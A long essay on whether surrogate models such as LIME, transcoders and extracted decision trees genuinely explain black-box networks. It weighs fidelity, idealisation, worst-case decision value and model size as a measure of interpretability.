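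This framing helps show why several explanations can fit equally well. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its single input to two units, P and Q, and its output is on if either unit is on. A circuit containing only P, only Q, or both reproduces the network's output. Someone who prefers small circuits would reject the one with both units but have no way to choose between the other two.

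Now suppose she also forces P on while the input is off. The network's output comes on, but the circuit with only Q predicts that it will stay off. Forcing Q on rules out the circuit with only P in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly every time, and she would have rejected it if she had chosen the simplest circuit instead of running more tests. In a large network, though, researchers do not know in advance which tests will distinguish the candidate circuits.

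To guard against dead salmon, the paper recommends applying the same method to many networks with random weights. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model, using simple classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive from the model's internal activity. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. A review's words carry much of its sentiment, and some of that information survives even in a random network.

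Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps would fail this test, because they score almost perfectly on random Pythia models. Passing it would still not make an explanation unique, because two incompatible algorithms could both fit a trained network better than they fit any random network.

### Replacement models for language models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built surrogate models that replace part of a language model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Individual MLP units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes the transcoder, a surrogate for an MLP. A transcoder has more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers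 hope that each will have one recognisable meaning.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version in which each unit, which they call a feature, reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs plus a penalty on active features. The penalty limits how many features are active for each token (a word or part of a word), but not how many exist. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The figures for the largest ones were:

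| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When features replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the *replacement model* chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still puts the agreement at about 50%.

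To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer. The local model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Even a transcoder with no features would match once all its errors were added back, so the exact match is not evidence that the features are right.

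Better evidence comes from perturbing the local model and the original in the same way and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. So the local model can match the original perfectly on a prompt and still respond differently when someone changes the same internal value in both.

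Researchers can use the local model to draw a graph of which features influenced which. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for their first letters, which in turn activate features for outputting "DAG". It does not show why the model attended to those words. Removing the least influential features typically makes a graph ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features together and study them in an interactive display.

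A replacement model therefore gives some support to the view that a known model can be very large. Nobody reads all 30 million features, but people can use the model because only a few hundred are active at once and many have a recognisable meaning. Its makers still required comprehension, but of the individual features and the graph for one prompt.

The preference for fewer active features can also distort the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen, which collapsed into features in the first layer when features could write to several layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides any intermediate steps the original model takes. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful*,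 a study posted on LessWrong, examined the problem in a small Boolean model whose workings were known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps, and common penalties on active features encouraged this.

### Successors in 2026

Researchers have since applied replacement models to other systems. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper used different prompts from Ameisen and colleagues and did not apply their filter for uncertain cases, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much transcoders have improved. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], without adding back any errors. The pictures kept their overall composition and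 style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) present the most direct challenge to transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features nearly copy single units in the original MLP. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

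They then built a replacement from the MLP's own units, keeping only the most active ones for each token. This replacement did badly on its own, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. With a small trained correction, it matched the original model's next-token predictions more closely than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP's outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems not to affect the model's behavior. The original units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but not when weakly active.

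Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. They found such a transcoder feature for about 76% of the phrases, but almost no such single MLP units. However, the transcoder features that do not correspond to MLP units varied more between training runs, and they did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. So the features that make a transcoder more readable than the original MLP are largely the ones with the least evidence that they describe how the MLP works.

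## Whether a simpler but inexact surrogate still explains

Transcoders are easier to read than the MLPs they replace, but they do not behave in quite the same way. With most surrogates, the explainer similarly accepts some error to get a model that people can follow. Critics say the error ruins the explanation, while defenders reply that scientists learn a great deal from theories they know to be false.

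### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that a perfect surrogate would make the black box unnecessary, and that people cannot trust an imperfect one because it gets the black box wrong on some inputs.

The claim about perfect surrogates holds only if the surrogates are interpretable. Rudin assumes they are when she adds that, in such a case, the original model would be interpretable too. But a tree with millions of nodes can match a network on all its data and still be too large for anyone to read. A lender with such a tree would have good reason to keep the network, which is far smaller, and would still lack an explanation its staff could follow.

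If a perfect surrogate is also short, Rudin is right that the lender can stop using the network. But that hardly counts against the surrogate, because the lender may have found the short rule only by training the network and studying it. Rudin also accepts that black boxes can be useful while people are still discovering what their data contain.

She gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, she says, one cannot trust the explanations or, therefore, the black box. But the lender can find many of the wrong explanations by running each applicant through both models. If the models disagree about 100 applicants out of 1,000, the lender can withhold the surrogate's explanation from those 100. The other 900 are more worrying because, as the COMPAS dispute showed, a surrogate can give the same output as the black box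 while relying on different features, and counting disagreements will not reveal this.

Distrusting the explanation also doesn't require distrusting the black box. A lender with ten years of repayment records has other grounds for trusting its network, and a poor explanation doesn't change the network's accuracy.

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models instead also rests on the claim that they usually predict about as well as black boxes. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions significantly. She claims comparable accuracy mainly for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. An equally accurate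 interpretable model is a better choice than a surrogate, whether or not the surrogate explains anything. But people still need to know how useful an inexact surrogate is when no such model exists.

She also describes a fault that has little to do with fidelity. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighted parts were almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" and the label "transverse flute". Such a picture may be correct, but it is incomplete because it doesn't show what led to one label rather than the other.

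Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The change of name might keep a judge from mistaking a regression for an account of how COMPAS works, but it doesn't settle whether such a summary can help someone understand the black box.

### Reasons given after the fact

A surrogate's errors are more serious in court, because a court usually wants to know the actual reasons for a decision. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that the explanations such methods produce are neither unique nor sincere, and that they come only after the decision. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" and the explanations "fool's gold".

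If several explanations fit the same decision, people may act differently depending on which one they receive. One local surrogate attributed the woman's refusal to her debts, and another attributed it to her missed payments. Someone reviewing a decision also needs to know the factors that produced it. Bill C-27, introduced in Canada in 2022, would have required organisations to disclose "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen also cite a 1943 US Supreme Court ruling that a court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. By that standard, even a plausible rationale from a surrogate trained after the decision would not be enough unless it also identified the original grounds.

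Blame depends on reasons too. An employer who rejects a candidate because of her race deserves a different response from one who rejects her for lack of experience, even though the decision is the same.

Babic and Cohen had made the medical version of this objection in a 2021 *Science* article with two colleagues. They warned that explanations built afterwards would give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a model works. Unlike Rudin, they expect interpretable models to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine. They would rather people face that trade-off than hide it behind a surrogate.

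Their objection is strong when someone has to judge a decision, but weaker when an applicant only wants to know what to change. She can test the surrogate's advice by asking the lender to run an altered application. If the network approves her with 10,000 less debt, the advice is sound, even if nothing in the network resembles the surrogate's formula. The explanation comes after the decision, but this matters less than Babic and Cohen suggest, because a pathologist also works out the cause of death afterwards and can still be right.

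### Idealisation

Fleisher defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs, so it cannot provide much understanding. He accepts both premises but denies the conclusion, because many scientific models have the same two faults and people learn from them anyway.

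His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ through a constant $R$. The model behind it treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. Physicists can correct for this by adding terms:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

$B$ and $C$ depend on the temperature and reflect how the molecules interact. In a thin gas, $n/V$ is small and the extra terms nearly vanish. As Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs*, we can then learn something true from the false assumption, namely that the interactions hardly matter under these conditions. In a highly compressed gas they do matter, and the law fails.

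Scientists also leave out things that do matter. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a game-theory model in which players meet repeatedly and do best by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, although bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually. These assumptions leave out real influences on bat evolution so that the effect of returning favours is easier to see.

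Fleisher argues that LIME works in much the same way. It replaces a complicated function with a weighted sum, gives a weight of zero to features that hardly matter near the case being explained, and ignores large changes that the applicant is unlikely to make. If LIME gives years in the job a weight of zero, the applicant learns that staying a few months longer would not help her, although the network may use that feature for other people.

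Fleisher concedes that a mistake can also make a model simpler, that LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare for now. His argument refutes the claim that an inexact surrogate can never explain, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does.

The comparison with science also justifies only some errors. The bat model leaves out some real causes to show another real cause. But a surrogate that cites an applicant's postcode when the network uses only her income shows a cause that does not exist, and neither the gas example nor the bat example justifies that kind of error.

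### Toy surrogates

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares surrogates with toy models, the extremely simple models used in science. A toy surrogate is a global surrogate that non-experts can understand, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Páez acknowledges that developers sometimes use surrogates that are black boxes, such as a shallow neural network trained to imitate a deep one. But he holds that a surrogate cannot be a black box if it is meant to help lay users understand an opaque model.

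This is narrower than saying that every surrogate must be simple, since it doesn't count against an engineer who uses a program to search an enormous tree. Páez also requires the surrogate's features to mean something to its users, so a tree that split on the activity of hidden units would fail no matter how small it was.

Páez does not think idealisation explains how toy surrogates work. Scientists introduce Galilean idealisations because a calculation is too hard, and hope to remove them once they have better methods. But removing every distortion from a toy surrogate would turn it back into the model it was meant to explain. Other idealisations, called Aristotelian or minimalist, keep only the factors that really make the difference. Fleisher and Sullivan apply this second kind to at least part of what LIME does. Páez replies that many surrogates can be equally accurate while using different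 features, but only one set of factors can be the one that really makes the difference.

That reply goes too far. We can often distinguish two surrogates that fit the lender's records equally well by running the network on invented applications, as with postcode and income. If many surrogates fit well, the records were not enough to choose between them, but there may still be a fact about which features the network uses. Also, the passage Páez quotes in support is about models that predict events in the world, where nobody can run the true model on invented inputs.

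Páez also rejects isomorphism and similarity as the link between a surrogate and a black box. The two may be different types of algorithm, he says, and nothing guarantees that they use the same features. He prefers a relation between the surrogate, the black box, and a user with some purpose. The surrogate represents the black box because someone uses it that way, and it is valuable if it helps that person use or influence the black box successfully.

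He sets two conditions for this. The surrogate must approximate the black box's performance to a reasonable degree, and its makers must test whether users can interpret it. The first condition again requires the models to be similar, but only in their outputs. Without it, a user could be satisfied with a surrogate that misled her.

Páez illustrates the account with a random forest that classifies patients by their risk of type 2 diabetes, using their prescriptions, diagnoses and demographic details. Another team had extracted a small decision tree from it. A patient can see from the tree that lower cholesterol together with less tobacco would significantly affect whether the forest puts her in the high-risk group. But the forest learned correlations from medical records, so the tree does not show whether those changes would keep her healthy. They might improve her classification without affecting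 the disease. Páez accepts that toy surrogates do not supply this kind of causal information, though he thinks they can suggest what to investigate.

Another of his examples, a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, supports Rudin better than it supports him. The checklist uses only a defendant's age and whether they have previously failed to appear in court. In a data set of 165,000 cases, it did about as well as random forests with 64 features. But its makers fitted it to the court data, not to the outputs of a black box, so it is a replacement for a random forest rather than a surrogate for one.

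### What an inexact explanation is worth to a decision-maker

Páez judges a surrogate by what it helps people do. The economists Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) make this test precise in *Explaining Models*. They consider a person who must choose an action $a$ from a finite list. Her payoff depends on the action, some inputs $x$, and the outputs $y = f(x)$ of a true model $f$ that she cannot understand. She can understand only a limited class of models, such as straight lines or polynomials up to a fixed degree.

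An "explainer" turns $f$ into a model from this class, written $\Gamma(f)$. It must leave a model unchanged if she can already understand it, and it must be linear, meaning that the explanation of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their explanations. Ordinary least squares, which picks the understandable model with the smallest average squared error, meets both requirements.

Yang and colleagues first assume that the inputs and outputs affect her payoff separately:

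$$u(x,y,a) = w_0(a) + x \cdot w_1(a) + y \cdot w_2(a)$$

The functions $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe how much she gains or loses from each action. If she wants the highest average payoff, a least-squares explanation serves her as well as the true model would. She can even act as if the explanation were true. Least squares preserves the average output, so $\mathbb{E}[\Gamma(f)(x)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x)]$, and with this payoff the average output is all she needs to know about $f$.

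The theorem therefore supports explanations less than it seems to. She would decide equally well if she knew only the average output, so the slopes of the regression, which people usually look at, add nothing to her decision. The theorem also fails if the effect of an output depends on the input, as it does for a lender that loses more by wrongly approving a large loan than a small one. The regression must also use the same distribution of inputs as her average payoff, and LIME uses a different one when it concentrates on cases near one applicant.

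For a person who cares about the worst case, Yang and colleagues prove that no explainer helps at all. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to allow a lender's network. The table gives the average benefit to borrowers in three equally large groups under two possible networks, together with the least-squares line:

| Missed payments | Network 1 | Network 2 | Line fitted to either network |
|---|---|---|---|
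| 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 125 |
| 1 | 100 | −1,900 | 50 |
| 2 | −50 | 950 | −25 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The regulator, who sees only the line, can tell that the average benefit is 50, but not whether the worst-off group loses 50 or 1,900.

If there were only three groups, she could work out the output for each from a curve with three coefficients. But features such as income can take infinitely many values, and the proof allows $f$ to be any bounded function of them. A finite number of coefficients then leaves the output undetermined at almost every input. This is true no matter how many coefficients she can understand, so a larger surrogate is no better for her than a small one if she does not know how far it departs from the network. An exact match does not have this problem, as Chang and colleagues' proof about the simulated car showed.

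Yang and colleagues show that, even for averages, a slight difference between the sample used for the regression and the real population can make the explanation worthless to someone who guards against every model consistent with it. Their proof allows outputs of any size, however. If a network only approves or refuses, and every possible group of applicants has a share of the sample within one percentage point of its share of the population, the network's approval rate in the sample is within one point of the true rate.

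Prior knowledge can also let the surrogate explain in the worst case. If the regulator knows from theory that the benefit never rises with the number of missed payments, she can rule out network 2, and every network that fits both the theory and the line costs the worst-off group at most 50. A guarantee that the line is never wrong by more than 50 would give her the same assurance. In both cases the surrogate is as inexact as before, but she now knows the most that the worst-off group could lose without the line showing it.

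Yang and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to recommend an action instead of explaining. This works if whoever makes the recommendation knows what the person values, but less well when one recommendation has to serve many people who want different things.

An explanation can also be useless because it adds nothing to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify text. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. But when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, most types of explanation added almost nothing to the information people were already using.

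### The charge of paradox

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, turn Rudin's dilemma into an argument that surrogate explanation contradicts itself. If a surrogate $M_2$ completely and faithfully represents the workings of a black box $M_1$, they say, both models are interpretable and the surrogate is superfluous. If it does not, the relation between the two models is opaque, and someone needs a third model, $M_3$, to explain it. The same question then arises about $M_3$, which starts an infinite regress. They compare this to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

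The comparison is poor because no model in the argument has to contain or describe itself. The claim about complete surrogates is also partly a matter of definition. Afroogh and colleagues define their terms so that a black box with a completely faithful surrogate "is no longer a black-box". Even if we accept the definition, a surrogate that makes a black box understandable has succeeded, since people would not have understood the black box without it.

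The regress depends on the assumption that people can learn from an imperfect model only if another model explains its imperfections, but they can measure the imperfections instead. Physicists can find out where the ideal gas law works by comparing its predictions with measurements of real gases, and a lender can compare its surrogate with its network on as many applicants as it likes. Both can stop when they know enough to answer their original question. This and Fleisher's point that a false model can still give understanding seem to me enough to answer the logical charge.

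Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends a similar standard called "bounded factivity", which means truth within limits that researchers state and test. Methods that do no better than assigning importance at random do not meet it. Oh also compares surrogates with human experts, who often reconstruct their reasons afterwards and whose attention does not always match what they report. This comparison gives surrogates less support, because people trust experts largely for their record, and a good record is a reason to trust a well-tested black box without being a reason to believe the explanation that comes with it.

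Afroogh and colleagues describe a second paradox, in which deep explanations are faithful but too complex to understand, while superficial ones are understandable but unfaithful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which is about explaining how a system identifies fake reviews, presents the same tension as a choice between two extremes, each weak where the other is strong. That is a reason to look for explanations in between. To establish a paradox, one would have to show that no explanation in between is ever good enough.

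Afroogh and colleagues' practical case is stronger than their logic. It covers only explanations meant to give end users justified trust, and they accept that the same tools help developers find faults. They cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when the clinicians used a biased model with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify a model's outputs instead, much as doctors rely on clinical trials of acetaminophen (paracetamol) without fully understanding how it works.

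Certification suits decisions that experts can check. It suits lending less well, because a refused applicant never gets the loan and nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it. A certificate also would not tell her why the lender refused her.

### When the errors do no harm

An inexact surrogate does no harm if its errors don't change the answer to the user's question and the user knows when they would. Sullivan gives a counterexample from 2021, when the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To simplify the calculation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The ideal gas law is also false, but the Dutch assumption changed the answer by shifting blame from roads to farms, and RIVM later removed it.

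Which errors matter therefore depends on the purpose. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* distinguishes the immediate aim of explaining a model from the ultimate aim, which varies with the setting. In law, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible when, for example, a hiring system ranks a Black woman last. A surrogate that cited a feature correlated with race might still forecast how many people the system would reject, but it would be useless for deciding whether the employer had discriminated.

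Boge suggests that the ultimate aim in medicine may be to save lives by getting patients to accept the most reliable treatment. He cites a conference audience that had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot whose workings nobody knew, with a 2% risk. All but one person chose the human. An explanation might change their minds, but a false one could do so as well. Patients would then consent on the basis of a mistake, so an error can do harm even when it serves the ultimate aim.

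Sullivan proposes rules for checking whether a surrogate distorts only what makes no difference. One, which she calls "map", requires the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every input. Another, "elimination", looks at the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. If $X$ is the full set of features and $I_e$ is the set that the surrogate $e$ treats as irrelevant, removing any of these must leave the black box's decision unchanged:

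$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I_e$$

Elimination can reveal an error that measuring fidelity does not. In the earlier example of the woman with two missed payments, the lender refuses anyone who has missed at least one payment and owes more than half their income. The rule "refuse anyone who owes more than 20,000" had a fidelity of 100% in one neighbourhood, but it leaves out missed payments. The black box would approve her if she had missed none, so the rule fails. A surrogate that includes both debts and missed payments passes, even though it leaves out her years in the job, because the black box doesn't use those either.

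The result depends on what "removing" a feature means. If we replaced her two missed payments with one, she would still be refused and the faulty rule would pass the test. The tester has to choose changes that matter to the person asking.

Elimination also needs a second test alongside it, because it checks only the features that a surrogate leaves out. Suppose a network refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000, and a surrogate refuses only those who earn less than that and live in a poorer district. The surrogate uses both features, so it passes elimination. To catch the mistake, the tester has to change a refused applicant's postcode to one in a richer district and see that the network still refuses her.

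Sullivan also considers a weaker rule, "prob", which requires only that a test succeed with a probability above some threshold. This may be enough for a developer looking for common faults, but an applicant wants the actual reason she was refused, not the most probable one. Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP often fall short. In one comparison, the best method of this type agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Other researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature.

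A surrogate that passes these tests can still mislead someone who does not know its limits. Physicists know not to use the ideal gas law at high pressure, but a loan applicant has no comparable training. If the lender tells her only that her debts were the reason, she may assume that paying them off will always help. It would be safer to tell her that the lender tested only debt reductions of up to 10,000, with her income and missed payments unchanged.

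## Model size as a measure of interpretability

A small model can be hard to understand, although researchers who accept errors in a surrogate to keep it small usually assume that people find smaller models easier to understand. Which of two models is smaller can also depend on how size is measured.

### Ways to count size

The usual measure of size depends on the type of model. For a linear model, researchers count the features with a non-zero weight. For a decision tree, they count the nodes or measure the depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path. For a list of rules, they count the rules, the conditions in the longest rule, or all the conditions in the list. For example, the surrogate that refuses anyone with two or more missed payments or with debts above half of yearly income has two rules with one condition each when written as a list. As a tree, it has a depth of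 two and five nodes, three of which are leaves.

Another measure, description length, is the number of bits it takes to write the model in an agreed code. It works for any type of model, but the result depends on the code.

*On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) finds that the vast majority of the papers it reviews equate interpretability with sparsity (having few non-zero terms). *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) notes that counts of rules or weights apply only to certain types of model, and lists alternatives such as the number of operations a computer performs to make a prediction. In the benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa and colleagues compare linear models by their number of non-zero weights and trees by their number of nodes, but do not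 compare linear models with trees. They say that these counts put bounds on the mental effort of understanding a model, but this is an assumption, because a count of nodes does not measure how much effort each node takes.

### LIME's objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and wrote the demand for simplicity into its formula:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

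- $f$ is the black box, and $x$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining.
- $G$ is a family of possible surrogates, such as all linear models, and $g$ is one of them.
- $\pi_x$ gives each input a weight that falls with its distance from $x$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$, with inputs near $x$ counting most.
- $\Omega(g)$ is the complexity of $g$, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights.
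- $\xi(x)$ is the explanation, meaning the surrogate with the lowest total.

In practice, LIME generates altered versions $z$ of the input, and $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the weighted squared gaps between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with it. The surrogate's input is $z'$, a simplified version of $z$ that people can read, such as a list of which words a text contains.

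If $\Omega$ were always zero and $G$ contained every possible model, the black box itself would be a perfect solution. Avoiding a copy therefore requires some restriction, and LIME restricts the explanation's type and size.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and to infinity if it uses more. If $K$ is 10, a surrogate that uses 11 words and matches the black box perfectly ranks below any surrogate that uses 10, however poorly that one matches. The formula doesn't measure whether people understand 10 words better than 11. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, but they used a constant value and left other values to future work.

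Short explanations can be useful. One classifier explained with LIME sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed a serious fault that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. But a longer list, ranked by weight, would probably have had the same words near the top, so the ranking may have helped more than the limit on length.

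### Limits and penalties

LIME's rule for text is a hard limit. The alternative is a penalty that grows with size, so that the surrogate can have more parts if they improve the match enough. The two can lead to different choices. Suppose the lender has three surrogates for its network:

| Rules | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 10 | 4% |

With a limit of eight rules, the lender would choose the surrogate with six. With a penalty of half a percentage point per rule, the totals for the surrogates with two, six and ten rules are 13, 12 and 9, so it would choose the one with ten. With a penalty of two points per rule, the totals are 16, 21 and 24, so it would choose the one with two. No per-rule penalty would lead it to choose the one with six, because the penalty would have to be below 0.75 points for six rules to beat two and above 1.25 points for six to beat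 ten.

A hard limit on size gives no reason to prefer a model smaller than the limit, while a penalty requires someone to decide how much extra fidelity justifies adding a rule. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) combines the two. The user sets caps on the number of rules, the length of the longest condition and the number of regions that the rules describe. Within those caps, the method balances agreement with the black box against having fewer conditions in total and less overlap between rules.

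The lender could also set a minimum fidelity and look for the smallest surrogate that reaches it. This suits someone who already knows which errors they can tolerate. If the lender accepts no errors, it is looking for the shortest exact equivalent, like the two-condition rule for the tiny lending network.

### Shrinking the region

The size a surrogate needs to reach a given fidelity also depends on how many inputs it has to cover. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this coverage and treat it as a third quantity alongside size and fidelity. In their example, a tree with a depth of five and seven leaves agrees with a black box on 92% of a grid of points that spans the data. In a smaller region, a tree of that size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could reach the same 92%. They imagine a curve showing the best fidelity a surrogate of each size can reach; the whole curve moves upwards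 when the region shrinks.

They tested this by drawing spheres of different sizes around an input, choosing random points inside each one and fitting surrogates to the black box's outputs. On diabetes data, they used linear surrogates with a penalty on the weights. As the sphere shrank, fidelity generally rose and the number of non-zero weights began to fall.

Small surrogates are simpler because they explain less of the black box, and many of them can add up to a large explanation. Lakkaraju and Caruana used rules to imitate a network that diagnosed depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. Their rules needed five regions to reach about 85% agreement with the network, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models.

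Changing the region can also reverse what a surrogate implies without changing its size. In another experiment by Poyiadzi and colleagues, every surrogate had two weights, one of which was positive in the largest region and negative in smaller regions. They sensibly recommend examining a range of regions instead of choosing one, but the user then has several surrogates to read.

### Trepan and rule extraction in the 1990s

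Researchers limited the size of surrogates long before LIME. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. They wanted the tree to be comprehensible and to classify cases as the network did. Some earlier algorithms had typically produced rule sets far too complex to comprehend.

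Trepan labels both real and invented cases with the network's answers. At each step it expands the node with the largest estimated gain in fidelity, which is the share of cases that reach the node multiplied by the share of those for which the tree's answer differs from the network's. It stops when the tree reaches a set number of questions, which was 15 in the experiments. Craven and Shavlik introduced this limit to keep the tree comprehensible, because describing a network closely can take a very large tree.

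They called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used size to represent it. One of Trepan's questions can combine several conditions, such as "are at least two of these three statements true?", so they counted both the questions and the symbols inside them. They compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data:

| Data set | Trepan's fidelity | Questions: C4.5 | Questions: Trepan | Symbols: C4.5 | Symbols: Trepan |
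|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

Trepan's trees contain fewer questions than conventional decision trees on all four data sets, but more symbols on three of the four. Craven and Shavlik argued from these figures that Trepan's trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they did not ask anyone to use the trees.

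### Notation and features

The same decisions can take very different amounts of space in different notations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least five of ten warning signs. In Trepan's notation, this policy is one question with ten symbols. Written as ordinary rules that each list five signs, it takes 252 rules with 1,260 conditions. The short version is clearly better here, but the size of a rule list depends on the notation as well as the decisions.

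The choice of features matters even more. The lender could add a feature called "network score", the output of its own network before the cut-off. The rule "refuse anyone whose network score is below zero" would then have one condition and 100% fidelity, but it would explain nothing. A real example would be less obvious, such as a "risk index" calculated from 30 other features. A count of rules or weights does not include the complexity of the features, but *Unifying VXAI* describes a separate measure for it, which would reveal the problem.

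In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) used LIME to explain a decision tree that identified which of 12 medieval copyists had written part of a Bible, based on ten measurements. They then replaced three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value. LIME's explanation became wrong, particularly about which measurements counted for or against a copyist, but its fidelity score ($R^2$) rose from 0.13 to 0.39. Both explanations ranked the same ten measurements, so a reader could not have detected the error from their size, and would have chosen the wrong explanation by comparing their fidelity scores.

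A count of non-zero weights also treats a tiny weight like a large one. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose measuring "effective complexity", which is how many of the most important features one must hold fixed so that changing the others has little effect on the prediction. A model with 100 non-zero weights might have an effective complexity of three. Effective complexity is a better guide to how much a person needs to remember, although someone has to decide how large an effect counts as "little".

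### Readable networks and unreadable trees

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself. By one strict standard, a person understands a model if she can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Linear models with very many features, long lists of rules and deep decision trees all fail this test. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than any of them. The tiny lending network has only eight non-zero numbers, so anyone can work out its answer by hand, while a linear model with 5,000 features would take 5,000 multiplications.

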